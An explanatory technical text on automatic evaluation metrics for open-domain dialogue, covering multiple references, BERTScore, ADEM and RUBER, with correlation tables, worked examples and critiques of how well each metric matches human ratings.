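Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, paid online workers to write more references for the test set of DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The test set has 6,740 contexts with one reply each. For every context, a worker wrote four more replies that differed from each other. In a sample, raters found 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals.

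When there are several references, the researchers compare a reply with each one separately and keep the highest score. In one example, a restaurant customer asks for the check and a system answers, "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you." Raters gave this reply the top mark, but its BLEU-2 score is only 0.03 against the original reference, a question about how everything was. One of the new references is "i'll be right back with it", and the score rises to 0.33 when all five references are used.

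The researchers then tested eleven metrics on 500 replies. Each of 100 contexts had five replies, one from each of four systems and one from a person. The table includes Skip-Thought and GenSen, which are neural networks that turn a whole sentence into a single embedding.

| Metric | Spearman, 1 reference | Spearman, 5 references | Pearson, 1 reference | Pearson, 5 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
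| BLEU-1 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Embedding average | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Vector extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Greedy matching | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Skip-Thought | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
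| GenSen | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Every metric improved, and the BLEU variants gained the most in Spearman correlation, but the best result was only 0.28. Both sentence networks did worse than vector extrema, although Liu and colleagues had hoped that better representations of whole sentences would help.

More references also corrected how human replies ranked against the systems. With one reference, human replies had an average BLEU-2 score of 0.051 over the whole test set, lower than three of the four systems. With several references, they scored 0.164, well above the best system's 0.106. Gupta and colleagues write that human replies then consistently come first, but in their results one neural network still scores slightly higher than people on vector extrema and greedy matching.

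### Why more references cannot finish the job

Gupta and colleagues also varied the number of references. The Pearson correlation rose steeply until there were three to five references, then slowly until about seven, and levelled off at around eight. They conclude that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough.

A longer curve comes from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *REAM#*. They collected posts from Chinese social media with up to 200 real replies each and had people rate 14 system replies to every post. For each of 500 test posts, they correlated the ratings of the 14 replies with BLEU scores, again keeping the highest score against any single reference. The average Pearson correlations were:

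| References per post | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.340 | 0.379 | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.417 | 0.425 |

The curve keeps rising, but very slowly. Going from 10 to 40 references, or two doublings, added 0.023 to the correlation. If each further doubling added about as much as those two did, reaching a correlation of 0.5 would take more than 3,000 references per post.

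The references also have to be good. Replacing half of a set of ten with replies to other posts lowered the correlation. A dull reference such as "I don't know" is a similar problem, because any system that produces the same reply gets a high score. How the references are combined matters too. Standard BLEU, which pools matches from all the references, did not improve as good ones were added.

The curves can flatten even when the references leave out many possible replies. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) says that people may produce different texts in the same situation because they want to communicate different things or because they word the same thing differently. Translations differ mainly in wording, but replies differ in both ways. An emergency operator who hears about a break-in can ask when it happened, whether anyone is hurt or whether the burglar is still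 in the house, or can promise to send help. Each of these replies can be worded in many ways. Five references can represent at most five aims and, for a metric that counts words, only five wordings.

Giulianelli and colleagues measured this variation in four tasks by comparing pairs of human texts written for the same input. Dialogue varied more in words, grammar and meaning than translation, text simplification and storytelling did, and many pairs of replies had no words in common. The dialogue data may exaggerate the variety somewhat, because annotators often wrote several replies each and were told to avoid short, generic ones. But Khayrallah, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot*, found similar variety in the sets of eight references they collected. The average Jaccard distance between replies was about 0.9, so two replies typically share only about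 a tenth of their combined vocabulary.

A simple model shows how the benefit can level off early. Suppose half of all good replies to a context have one of four common aims, each equally frequent, while every reply in the other half has an aim so unusual that no reference will share it. If references are a random sample of good replies, the chance that at least one of n references has the same aim as a new good reply is

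½ × (1 − (7/8)ⁿ)

The share of good replies that match a reference is 6% with one reference, 24% with five, 37% with ten and 47% with twenty. It can never exceed 50%, so the curve flattens while half of all good replies still have no match.

The number of references needed also depends on the context. Gupta and colleagues compare "Would you like to dance?", which invites a limited range of answers, with "What did you do yesterday?", and suggest collecting more references for the more open question. That would make better use of a fixed budget. But almost anything a person can do in a day is a possible answer to the second question, so no list of references could be complete. Sai and colleagues say that collecting every relevant reply is prohibitively expensive.

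Language models may make it easier to obtain more references. In *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, Lee, Lee and Gan (2025) prompt and train models to generate several different good replies to one context. These replies could serve as references, although they still wouldn't cover every good reply.

### How BERTScore compares meanings

Matching by meaning should at least remove the need for a separate reference for every wording. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

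BERTScore passes the reference and the candidate separately through BERT or a similar pretrained language model, which produces an embedding for each token (a word or part of a word). Unlike the fixed word embeddings in greedy matching, these depend on the rest of the sentence, so "like" has a different embedding in "people like cars" than in "it looks like rain". BERTScore then matches tokens the same way greedy matching matches words, and several tokens may have the same match.

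For k reference tokens xᵢ, m candidate tokens yⱼ and cosine similarity s,

R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ s(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

R is recall, the average best match for the reference's tokens. P is precision, the average best match for the candidate's tokens. Take the candidate "many consumers prefer imported cars", with invented similarities:

| Reference | many | consumers | prefer | imported | cars |
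|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.50 | **0.80** | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| like | 0.35 | 0.40 | **0.85** | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| foreign | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | **0.85** | 0.50 |
| cars | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | **0.95** |

Recall is the average of the highest values in the four rows, 0.86. Precision is the average of the highest values in the five columns, 0.79, and is lowered by "many", which has no close counterpart. The F score is 0.82. Plain word overlap would find only one match, "cars". BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight than common ones.

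Raw scores are easy to misread because even unrelated sentences score highly. *RECOM* (2026), a study of answers to open-ended questions on Reddit, warns that a raw F of 0.85 does not mean an answer is 85% similar to its reference. Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (F − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 would become 0.25. Rescaling does not change the ranking of the replies.

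Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on translations and image captions, not on dialogue. For single sentences translated from German into English, its Kendall correlation with human ratings, another measure of agreement in ranking, was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for BLEU. They also used pairs of similar sentences, some true paraphrases and others with swapped words, such as "a flight from New York to Florida" and "a flight from Florida to New York". BERTScore gave a true paraphrase a higher score than a false one about 69% of the time, compared with 53% for BLEU, which is barely better than chance.

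### A paraphrase and a different valid reply

In the ratings that Mehri and Eskenazi collected, BERTScore lost this advantage. The turn-level Spearman correlations with overall quality, using one reference, were:

| Metric | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, base model | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore, large model | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| METEOR | 0.34 | 0.25 |

These figures give no evidence that BERT's embeddings improve on METEOR's stems and synonym lists, or that a larger model helps. But they come from only 300 and 240 replies, too few to establish that METEOR is better.

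A reference-based metric can undervalue a good reply in two ways. One is by missing a paraphrase. Sai and colleagues give the context "I like dancing and swimming, what about you?" and the possible answer "I paint in my free time". If that answer is the reference and a system replies "Painting is my hobby", word overlap misses most of the similarity, but embeddings can recover it.

Another of their valid answers is "I do not have time for hobbies right now". This is not a paraphrase of the reference, so a low similarity score is accurate. The mistake is treating similarity to the reference as quality. Better embeddings cannot correct that, and a more precise measure of meaning might even lower the score by removing credit for a shared topic. *MPCEval* (2026), a benchmark for conversations among several people, groups BERTScore with BLEU and ROUGE because all three implicitly assume a single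 correct response.

The test with valid replies and random lines shows that embeddings help little when good replies differ in content. With one reference, BERTScore was right 63.7% of the time and BLEU-1 61.3%. With four references, BERTScore reached about 69% and BLEU-1 about 70%. The metrics did no better even though Sai and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each to give it the best chance, and random lines are the easiest bad replies to detect.

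Using BERTScore with more references improves little on using BLEU with more references. On the Chinese posts, Gao and colleagues found that BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.355 with three references to 0.431 with forty, but it was within 0.02 of BLEU's at every number of references they tested.

BERTScore has a clearer advantage where the question largely determines the content of the answer. *Lexara-RF* (2026) evaluates systems that answer questions about data with text and charts. BERTScore's correlation with human judgement there was 0.46, compared with 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.18 for BLEU. A request for last year's sales by region leaves little choice about what to report, so good answers probably differ mostly in wording, which embeddings can handle. Metrics designed for that task still did substantially better than BERTScore.

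## Learning from human ratings: ADEM

BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore all apply a fixed formula, and none of them uses the context. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe and colleagues instead collected human ratings of replies and trained a metric to predict the ratings. Their metric, ADEM (automatic dialogue evaluation model), compares a reply with both the context and a reference.

### From text to a score

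ADEM first turns each text into an embedding with a recurrent neural network. Such a network reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers after each, so the final list reflects the whole text. The lower level of ADEM's encoder reads the words of each turn, and the upper level combines the turns, which helps preserve information from early in the conversation.

The ratings play no part in training this encoder. Lowe and colleagues took it from a dialogue system that they had trained to predict the next turn of Twitter conversations, and then compressed its embeddings from 2,000 numbers to 50. If c, r and g are the embeddings of the context, the reply and the reference, the score is

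score = (cᵀMr + gᵀNr − α) / β

M and N are 50-by-50 matrices, and α and β are constants that initially place the scores between 1 and 5. Each of the bilinear terms cᵀMr and gᵀNr multiplies every number in one embedding by every number in the other, weights the products by the matrix entries, and adds them up. Training changes only M and N, which together contain 5,000 numbers.

Before training, both matrices are identity matrices, so each term multiplies matching positions and adds the results. Suppose the embeddings had two numbers each, with c = (2, 1), g = (1, 2), α = 0 and β = 2. A reply with the embedding (1, 1) would get 3 from the context and 3 from the reference, for a score of (3 + 3 − 0) / 2 = 3. A reply with the embedding (1, 0) would get 2 and 1, for a score of (2 + 1 − 0) / 2 = 1.5.

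At this stage ADEM measures only similarity, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of −0.09 with human ratings. Training adjusts M and N to minimise the sum of (score − rating)² over the rated replies, plus a penalty for large entries in the matrices.

### 4,104 rated replies

The training data cover 1,026 Twitter contexts with four replies each. One reply came from a keyword search, one from a neural retrieval system called the Dual Encoder, one from a neural network called HRED that composes its own replies, and one from an online worker. Other workers rated each reply's overall quality from 1 to 5. In trials, Lowe and colleagues had also asked how informative a reply was and how much background knowledge the context required, but raters agreed too little on either question.

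The ADEM researchers paid for only one rating per reply so that they could cover as many replies as possible. On a shared set of contexts, the median kappa between raters was 0.63, after the researchers excluded the raters who agreed least with the others. If that figure applies to single ratings, even a perfect metric could reach a correlation of only about 0.8 with them.

Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM on 2,872 of the replies, used 616 to choose settings and tested it on the remaining 616, which had different contexts. They also trained one version that used only the context and another that used only the reference.

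| Metric | Turn level, Spearman | Turn level, Pearson | System level, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| ADEM, context only | 0.37 | 0.36 | – |
| ADEM, reference only | 0.35 | 0.36 | – |
| ADEM | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

BLEU-2's Spearman correlation with human ratings is much lower here than the 0.36 that Liu and colleagues found on Twitter. Lowe and colleagues traced most of the difference to a marker at the start of every turn in the older data, which BLEU had counted as a shared word. When they removed the markers, the correlation on that data fell to 0.07.

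ADEM's advantage comes partly from its ability to give high scores to good replies that share no words with the reference. In one exchange, someone remarks that a friend is the second person that week to recommend a Roku, a device for streaming television. On the same scale, the rater gave the reply "because it's brilliant" a 5, ADEM gave it 4.7, and BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L each gave it only 1. ADEM also did about as well with the context alone as with the reference alone, although Lowe and colleagues had expected scoring without a reference to be much harder.

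The system-level correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence, because it was calculated from four points, one for each source of replies. ADEM was also trained on replies from all four sources, so it could have reached this figure by learning how good each source usually is.

### Replies from an unseen system

A developer normally needs scores for a new system, whose replies no one has rated yet. To simulate this, Lowe and colleagues retrained ADEM on replies from three of the four sources and tested it on replies from the fourth. The table gives Spearman correlations.

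| Source removed from training | All test replies | Replies from the removed source |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| HRED | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| People | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Removing a random quarter of the training data gave a correlation of 0.38 on all test replies, so the smaller amount of data explains little of the drop in the last column. The result for HRED is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so Lowe and colleagues are generous in concluding that ADEM generalises to every source except the Dual Encoder. Each figure in the last column comes from only about 154 replies, so the true value for the Dual Encoder could be from about −0.13 to 0.18.

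The two columns also differ in difficulty. Across all test replies, a metric can do better by scoring human-written replies above those found by keyword search, because the human ones are usually better. This doesn't help when all the replies come from one source. Lowe and colleagues do not report how well the fully trained ADEM ranks replies within each source, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the unfamiliar system and how much to the harder task. Either way, the low figures are the relevant ones for a developer who wants to compare replies from one new system.

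### Why the scores stay close to the average

Under squared error, the best prediction for replies that ADEM cannot tell apart is their average rating, because squared error penalizes one large mistake more than several small ones that add up to the same total. Suppose raters gave half of these replies a 1 and half a 5. Predicting 5 for all of them is right half the time and off by 4 the other half, so the average squared error is 8. Predicting 3 is off by 2 every time, so the average squared error is only 4.

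A metric's scores span a narrower range when it can learn less from its inputs. For the best linear prediction, the standard deviation of the scores equals that of the ratings multiplied by the correlation between the two. Zhao, Lala and Kawahara (2020), in *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*, trained their own version of ADEM on conversations from DailyDialog. The human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.42, and ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.34 with them. The formula therefore gives a standard deviation of 0.48 for the scores, compared with an actual figure of 0.51.

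When most replies score nearly the same, small and irrelevant influences can change their order, although a narrow range of scores does not by itself lower the correlation.

### Reversed sentences and a stock reply

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested how easily this happens. They took Twitter replies with an average human rating of 4 or higher, altered them by simple rules, and counted how often ADEM scored the altered reply above the original. For some of the changes, they also asked people to rate 150 altered replies.

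| Change to the reply | Altered reply scored higher | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation removed | 64% | 4.8 |
| 25 very common words removed | 60% | 4.6 |
| Longer list of common words removed | 38% | 4.2 |
| Only nouns, pronouns and verbs kept | 57% | 2.8 |
| Most words replaced by synonyms | 68% | – |
| Some words repeated at random | 38% | – |
| Words jumbled | 47% | – |
| Word order reversed | 49% | – |
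| Only nouns kept | 51% | – |
| Replaced by "fantastic! how are you?" | 87% | – |

The results for punctuation and synonyms are odd but fairly harmless, since these changes should barely affect a reply's quality. Reversing or jumbling the words usually turns a reply into nonsense, yet ADEM scored the altered version higher about half the time. Its encoder reads words in order, but its training data contained no deliberately scrambled replies, so training did little to make its scores depend on word order.

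The original replies scored an average of only 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Repeating the context as the reply scored 3.03.

For each conversation, Sai and colleagues also searched about 470,000 tweets for the reply that ADEM would score highest. ADEM gave these replies an average of 3.93, well above its average for the genuine replies, but people gave a sample of them an average of 1.9. In one conversation, someone says they are getting over a cold. ADEM gave 2.9 to a reply expressing hope that the cold clears up soon and 3.9 to an offer of something autographed. Training a dialogue system to maximise a metric involves a similar search.

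### The linear-algebra explanation

For a given context and reference, everything in ADEM's formula except the reply is fixed. The score can therefore be written as

score = a·r − α/β, where a = (Mᵀc + Nᵀg)/β

This is a linear function of the reply's embedding. In the two-number example, a is (1.5, 1.5), and a reply halfway between the two earlier ones, at (1, 0.5), scores 2.25, halfway between 1.5 and 3. If two different good replies both score 4.5, any reply whose embedding lies between theirs also scores 4.5, regardless of its meaning. This suits dialogue poorly, because good replies to one context can be far apart, with bad ones in between. Sai and colleagues suggest a non-linear score.

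Sai and colleagues also argue that multiplying embeddings makes them bunch together. The idea comes from *Towards Understanding the Geometry of Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Chandrahas, Sharma and Talukdar, 2018), which studied embeddings for facts such as who is mayor of which city. Methods that multiplied embeddings produced ones that pointed in much the same direction, while methods that added and subtracted them produced widely scattered ones. Conicity measures this bunching as the average cosine between each embedding and the mean of them all. Sai and colleagues found a conicity of 0.59 for ADEM's embeddings of 200,000 Twitter replies. A linear formula tends to give similar scores to replies with similar embeddings.

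The second argument doesn't fully explain ADEM's narrow scores. The methods that Chandrahas and colleagues studied learn their embeddings together with the score. ADEM's encoder was fixed before training on the ratings began, so the scoring formula could not have made the replies' embeddings more similar. M and N could also have magnified the remaining differences if those had helped predict the ratings. Squared error combined with weak information is a simpler explanation, and it fits the numbers from Zhao and colleagues.

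### What ratings cost and what they offer

Lowe, the lead author, later published a critique of ADEM on ML Retrospectives, a website where researchers reassess their own papers. It describes a check by a student who wrote 84 replies by hand. ADEM gave short replies the same average score, 3.5, whether they were relevant or irrelevant, while long relevant replies averaged 3.1. Lowe blames the data collection. The workers who wrote the human replies earned little and kept them as short as possible, so ADEM learned to associate shortness with quality. The team had noticed this and tried to balance the lengths during training, but apparently did not fully succeed.

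Lowe also reports that, in an experiment the original paper left out, ADEM's scores did not correlate at all with the human ratings that Liu and colleagues had collected, even for Twitter. The conversations came from the same website, but the replies and the raters were different. According to The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*, other researchers told Lowe that ADEM worked poorly on their data. Yeh and colleagues later found correlations close to zero on most of the datasets they used.

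More ratings of the same kind would probably not have solved the problem. When Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM on different amounts of data in a separate experiment, its Spearman correlation was 0.40 with half of the training replies and 0.41 with all of them. The data lacked variety in systems, topics and raters, and adding variety would have meant paying workers for another round of ratings. Other researchers could not build on the existing ratings either. The university's ethics board did not allow their release because the team had not told the workers that their data might become public.

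Yeh and colleagues say that researchers turned to training metrics without ratings because ratings are expensive and training on them risks fitting a metric to particular topics and systems. RUBER, for example, learns from unrated conversations. Large language models can depend on particular systems too, as small recurrent networks do. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained large language models to pick the correct one of two answers. On mathematics problems, every judge trained on answers from older, weaker models did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. The labels recorded whether an answer was correct, not what people preferred, so the problem can arise even without human disagreement in the labels.

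Yet ratings are the only direct evidence of what people prefer. A metric trained without them depends on its designer's assumptions, for instance that the recorded reply is good and a random one is bad. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, first by negative sampling and then on 720 rated replies. The resulting metric used no reference. On 90 test replies, its Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.64, compared with 0.34 for their version of ADEM. Training on only about 100 rated replies gave nearly the same result.

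The evaluator also worked on another dataset. It reached 0.69 on PersonaChat after training on DailyDialog ratings, but only 0.50 on DailyDialog after training on PersonaChat ratings. Zhao and colleagues collected both sets of ratings by the same procedure, so the experiment tested new topics much more than new kinds of dialogue system.

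## Combining a reference with the preceding message: RUBER

RUBER stands for "referenced metric and unreferenced metric blended evaluation routine" (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2018). Like ADEM, it compares a reply with the context and with a reference, but training it doesn't require human ratings. It computes a separate score for each comparison and then combines the two. The only context it uses is the message just before the reply.

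An example from the RUBER paper, translated from Chinese, shows why the metric compares a reply with both the reference and the preceding message. Someone asks, "Why not adopt one?", and the reference reply is "I hope so, but it's hard to find one". A system's reply of "I'm looking for one from my friends" is close in meaning to the reference. "OK, thank you for your advice" also suits the message, but it differs from the reference, so it can get credit only when compared with the message.

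### The referenced half

RUBER scores a reply against the reference without training anything beyond the word embeddings. For each position in the embeddings, it takes the highest and the lowest value among the words of the reply, so embeddings of 50 numbers produce a list of 100. RUBER does the same for the reference, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two lists.

RUBER's pooling is a variant of vector extrema, which keeps only the value furthest from zero at each position. Suppose the largest and smallest values at one position are 0.8 and −0.7 in the reply, and 0.7 and −0.8 in the reference. The texts are almost the same at this position, but vector extrema keeps 0.8 for the reply and −0.8 for the reference. RUBER keeps both values from each text, and the cosine between (0.8, −0.7) and (0.7, −0.8) is 0.99.

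### The unreferenced half

A neural network scores the reply against the message. One part processes the words of the message forwards and backwards to produce an embedding c, and another does the same for the reply to produce r. Both parts are gated recurrent units, which are recurrent networks that learn how much to keep from earlier words. The network also computes cᵀMr, the same kind of term as in ADEM, where M is a learned matrix. A small network then turns c, r and cᵀMr into a score between 0 and 1.

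Training uses negative sampling. For each message c with its true reply g, the program draws a random reply n from elsewhere in the data and computes the loss

J = max(0, Δ − s(c, g) + s(c, n))

where s is the network's score and Δ is a margin, which Tao and colleagues set to 0.05. If the true reply scores 0.60 and the random one 0.58, the loss is 0.03, and training adjusts the network to widen the gap. If the random reply scores 0.50, the loss is zero and nothing changes.

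The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same message. Adding 0.2 to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so training does not ensure that a score of 0.6 means the same for one message as for another. Yet a turn-level correlation compares the scores of replies to many different messages.

### Combining the halves

Because the two scores have different ranges, RUBER first rescales each one:

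scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Tao and colleagues tried four ways to combine the scaled scores. For a reply with 0.2 from one half and 0.9 from the other, the results are:

- minimum: 0.2
- geometric mean: √(0.2 × 0.9), or 0.42
- arithmetic mean: 0.55
- maximum: 0.9

The minimum is high only if both halves approve of the reply, whereas the maximum needs the approval of just one.

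If the lowest and highest scores come from the replies under test, a reply's score depends on the other replies in the batch. In the invented example below, the raw referenced scores run from 0.5 to 0.9 until someone adds a very poor reply that scores 0.1.

| Reply | Raw referenced score | Scaled unreferenced score | Arithmetic mean before | Arithmetic mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
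| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The extra reply shrinks the differences between the other referenced scores, so the unreferenced half has more influence and A now ranks above B. A developer can avoid this by fixing the two limits in advance.

### The test on Chinese forums

Tao and colleagues trained RUBER on about 1.45 million message–reply pairs from Douban, a Chinese forum. They tested it on 300 replies from a retrieval system and 300 from a neural network that composes its own. Nine volunteers rated each reply 0, 1 or 2. The published version adds a test that was not in the 2017 preprint, applying the same trained metric to 150 replies to messages from another forum, Baidu Tieba. The table gives Spearman correlations.

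| Metric | Douban, retrieval | Douban, neural | Tieba, neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.17 | −0.05 | undefined |
| ROUGE | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Referenced half | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Unreferenced half | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| RUBER, minimum | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| RUBER, geometric mean | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| RUBER, arithmetic mean | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
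| RUBER, maximum | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| One rater with another, average | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

BLEU-4 here counts only runs of four words.

On Douban, the unreferenced half did better than the referenced half, and every combination except the maximum did better than either. Combining the halves helps because their errors differ. If two uncorrelated scores have the same spread and each correlates with the ratings at 0.26, their average correlates with the ratings at 0.26 × √2, or about 0.37. On Tieba, the geometric mean's correlation was close to 0.37.

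RUBER matched human ratings clearly less well than a single volunteer did, although Tao and colleagues describe its correlation as near-human. They compare its 0.49 with the 0.50 between raters. But the 0.50 comes from comparing one person's ratings with another's, and both sets are noisy. RUBER was compared with the average of all nine raters, which is much less noisy. A fairer comparison is how well one rater agrees with the average of the other eight. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that average has a reliability of 0.89, so the expected correlation is √(0.50 × 0.89), or about 0.67. For the neural system, it is about 0.64, compared with RUBER's 0.45. A perfect metric could have reached about 0.95. Tao and colleagues rejected a comparison between two groups of raters because averaging makes groups agree too well, but averaging also raises RUBER's correlation.

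They call the loss of performance on Tieba slight, but the unreferenced half's correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, hardly better than ROUGE's. Zhao and colleagues found a larger drop between two English datasets. On PersonaChat replies, their version of RUBER had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 after training on PersonaChat, but only 0.17 after training on DailyDialog. On DailyDialog replies, the correlation was 0.31 after training on DailyDialog and 0.06 after training on PersonaChat. These tests are small, but they suggest that developers should retrain RUBER for each new kind of conversation, which is feasible because training requires only recorded conversations.

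### Does the reference help?

Zhao and colleagues also tested the two halves separately. Of their 90 test replies from DailyDialog, 13 were the reference replies themselves, to which any similarity measure gives a perfect score. When they removed these, the Spearman correlations changed as follows.

| Metric | All 90 replies | 77 replies without the references |
|---|---|---|
| Referenced half | 0.29 | 0.13 |
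| Unreferenced half | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| RUBER | 0.31 | 0.41 |

RUBER's referenced half mostly identified the reference itself and did little to separate good replies from bad ones among the rest. The right-hand column is more relevant in practice, because a dialogue system rarely reproduces the reference word for word.

With 77 replies, a correlation of 0.13 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.34, so the true drop could be small. Zhao and colleagues also compared sentence embeddings from a recurrent network, rather than the highest and lowest values of word embeddings. In Tao and colleagues' test, all the replies came from dialogue systems, and the referenced half still reached 0.32. The usefulness of the referenced half probably depends on the data and on how the developer represents the sentences.

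More evidence against the reference comes from BERT-RUBER, an improved version by Ghazarian, Galstyan and colleagues (2019), in *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings*. They considered three changes to the unreferenced half:

- embeddings from BERT instead of fixed word embeddings
- pooling, which takes the maximum or the mean at each position of the embeddings, instead of a recurrent network
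- cross-entropy loss, which trains the network to output 1 for true replies and 0 for random ones, instead of the margin loss

They trained every combination on DailyDialog and tested it on 300 replies from one neural system, each with three ratings from online workers. The Spearman correlations were:

| Sentence representation | Loss | Fixed embeddings | BERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Margin | 0.30 | 0.31 |
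| Recurrent network | Cross-entropy | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Maximum | Margin | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Maximum | Cross-entropy | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Mean | Margin | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Mean | Cross-entropy | 0.06 | 0.29 |

RUBER's original design is at the top left. Replacing only the embeddings hardly changed its Spearman correlation, although its Pearson correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.38. The best result required all three changes. It is probably somewhat too high, because Ghazarian and colleagues picked the best of twelve versions using the same 300 replies they used to report the result.

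Cross-entropy gives the scores a fixed meaning across messages, which the margin loss does not. But cross-entropy improved the results in only three of the six comparisons, so this weakness of the margin loss may matter less in practice than it seems.

Adding the referenced half did not improve either metric. The unreferenced half of the original RUBER had a correlation of 0.30 alone and at best 0.23 when combined with the referenced half. For BERT-RUBER, the correlation was 0.45 without the reference, 0.44 with the maximum, 0.34 with the mean and 0.09 with the minimum. On Douban, the maximum had been the worst of the four methods, and the minimum had been one of the better ones. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that differences in the data or the language could explain the contradiction, but they did not test this.

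### What random replies teach

The unreferenced half, like USR and other later metrics trained on random replies, can learn to check only whether the reply has the same topic as the message. Because most random replies are off topic, this check can be enough to score the true reply 0.05 higher than a random one. The loss is then zero, so training doesn't correct the network further.

Sai and colleagues built the DailyDialog++ dataset partly to test for this. Besides valid replies, annotators wrote five irrelevant ones for each of 11,429 contexts, using words from the context or related words. Other annotators checked that these adversarial replies were irrelevant. In one conversation, a person claims they can do 30 push-ups a minute. A valid reply is "Start your timer, here we go", and an adversarial one is "Push up the window and look out for a minute".

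The researchers trained several reference-free scorers, including the unreferenced halves of RUBER and BERT-RUBER, a larger version of RUBER's half called RUBER-Large, and their own metric, DEB. DEB is a BERT model that they trained further on 654 million message–reply pairs from Reddit and an equal number of random replies. They then trained each scorer on DailyDialog++ and measured how often it classified test replies correctly. Half of the test replies were valid.

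| Metric | Trained on random: random test | Trained on random: adversarial test | Trained on both: random test | Trained on both: adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBER | 78.2% | 65.0% | 75.1% | 83.9% |
| RUBER-Large | 82.4% | 68.9% | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| BERT-RUBER | 74.7% | 60.1% | 73.9% | 86.6% |
| DEB | 88.3% | 66.8% | 88.7% | 92.7% |

When trained only on random replies, every scorer did much worse on the adversarial test. The overall results understate the problem because they include valid replies. DEB recognised 88% of the valid replies but rejected only 46% of the adversarial ones.

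The Reddit training, which supplied more random replies, raised the original BERT model's accuracy from 72.7% to 84.2% on the random test, but only from 58.1% to 59.8% on the adversarial one.

A scorer can also tell random replies from true ones with little use of word order, since both are equally grammatical. When Sai and colleagues reversed the order of the words in valid replies, the share that RUBER classified as valid fell only from 78% to 71%, while DEB's share fell from 88% to 60%.

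Random replies that happen to fit the context are wrongly labelled as irrelevant, but this seems to be the smaller problem. Sai and colleagues avoided short, generic lines when sampling, and annotators confirmed that 95% of 500 random replies were irrelevant.

### Training on harder replies

Training on both kinds of wrong reply largely closes the gap (last two columns of the table). Adding adversarial replies for only about 100 contexts raised the share of such replies that DEB rejected from 46% to 71%. But the annotators who wrote the training and test replies had the same instructions, and the adversarial replies average 13.8 words, compared with 10.1 for the valid ones. A scorer could have learned to recognise the annotators' habits, such as writing longer adversarial replies, as well as irrelevance.

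A scorer tends to learn to detect only the kind of mistake in its training data. *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (2020) reports that, on PersonaChat, RUBER gave random lines an average score of 0.30 after training on replies with the wrong meaning, but 0.87 after training only on grammatically damaged ones.

A metric's success on adversarial replies is also a poor guide to how well it scores replies from real systems. Sai and colleagues collected ratings of replies from five dialogue systems and compared them with the scores of metrics trained on random replies. DEB had a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with the ratings and RUBER-Large 0.26, although RUBER-Large did slightly better on the adversarial test. RUBER had 0.13 and BERT-RUBER only 0.01, far below the 0.45 that Ghazarian and colleagues had found for BERT-RUBER.

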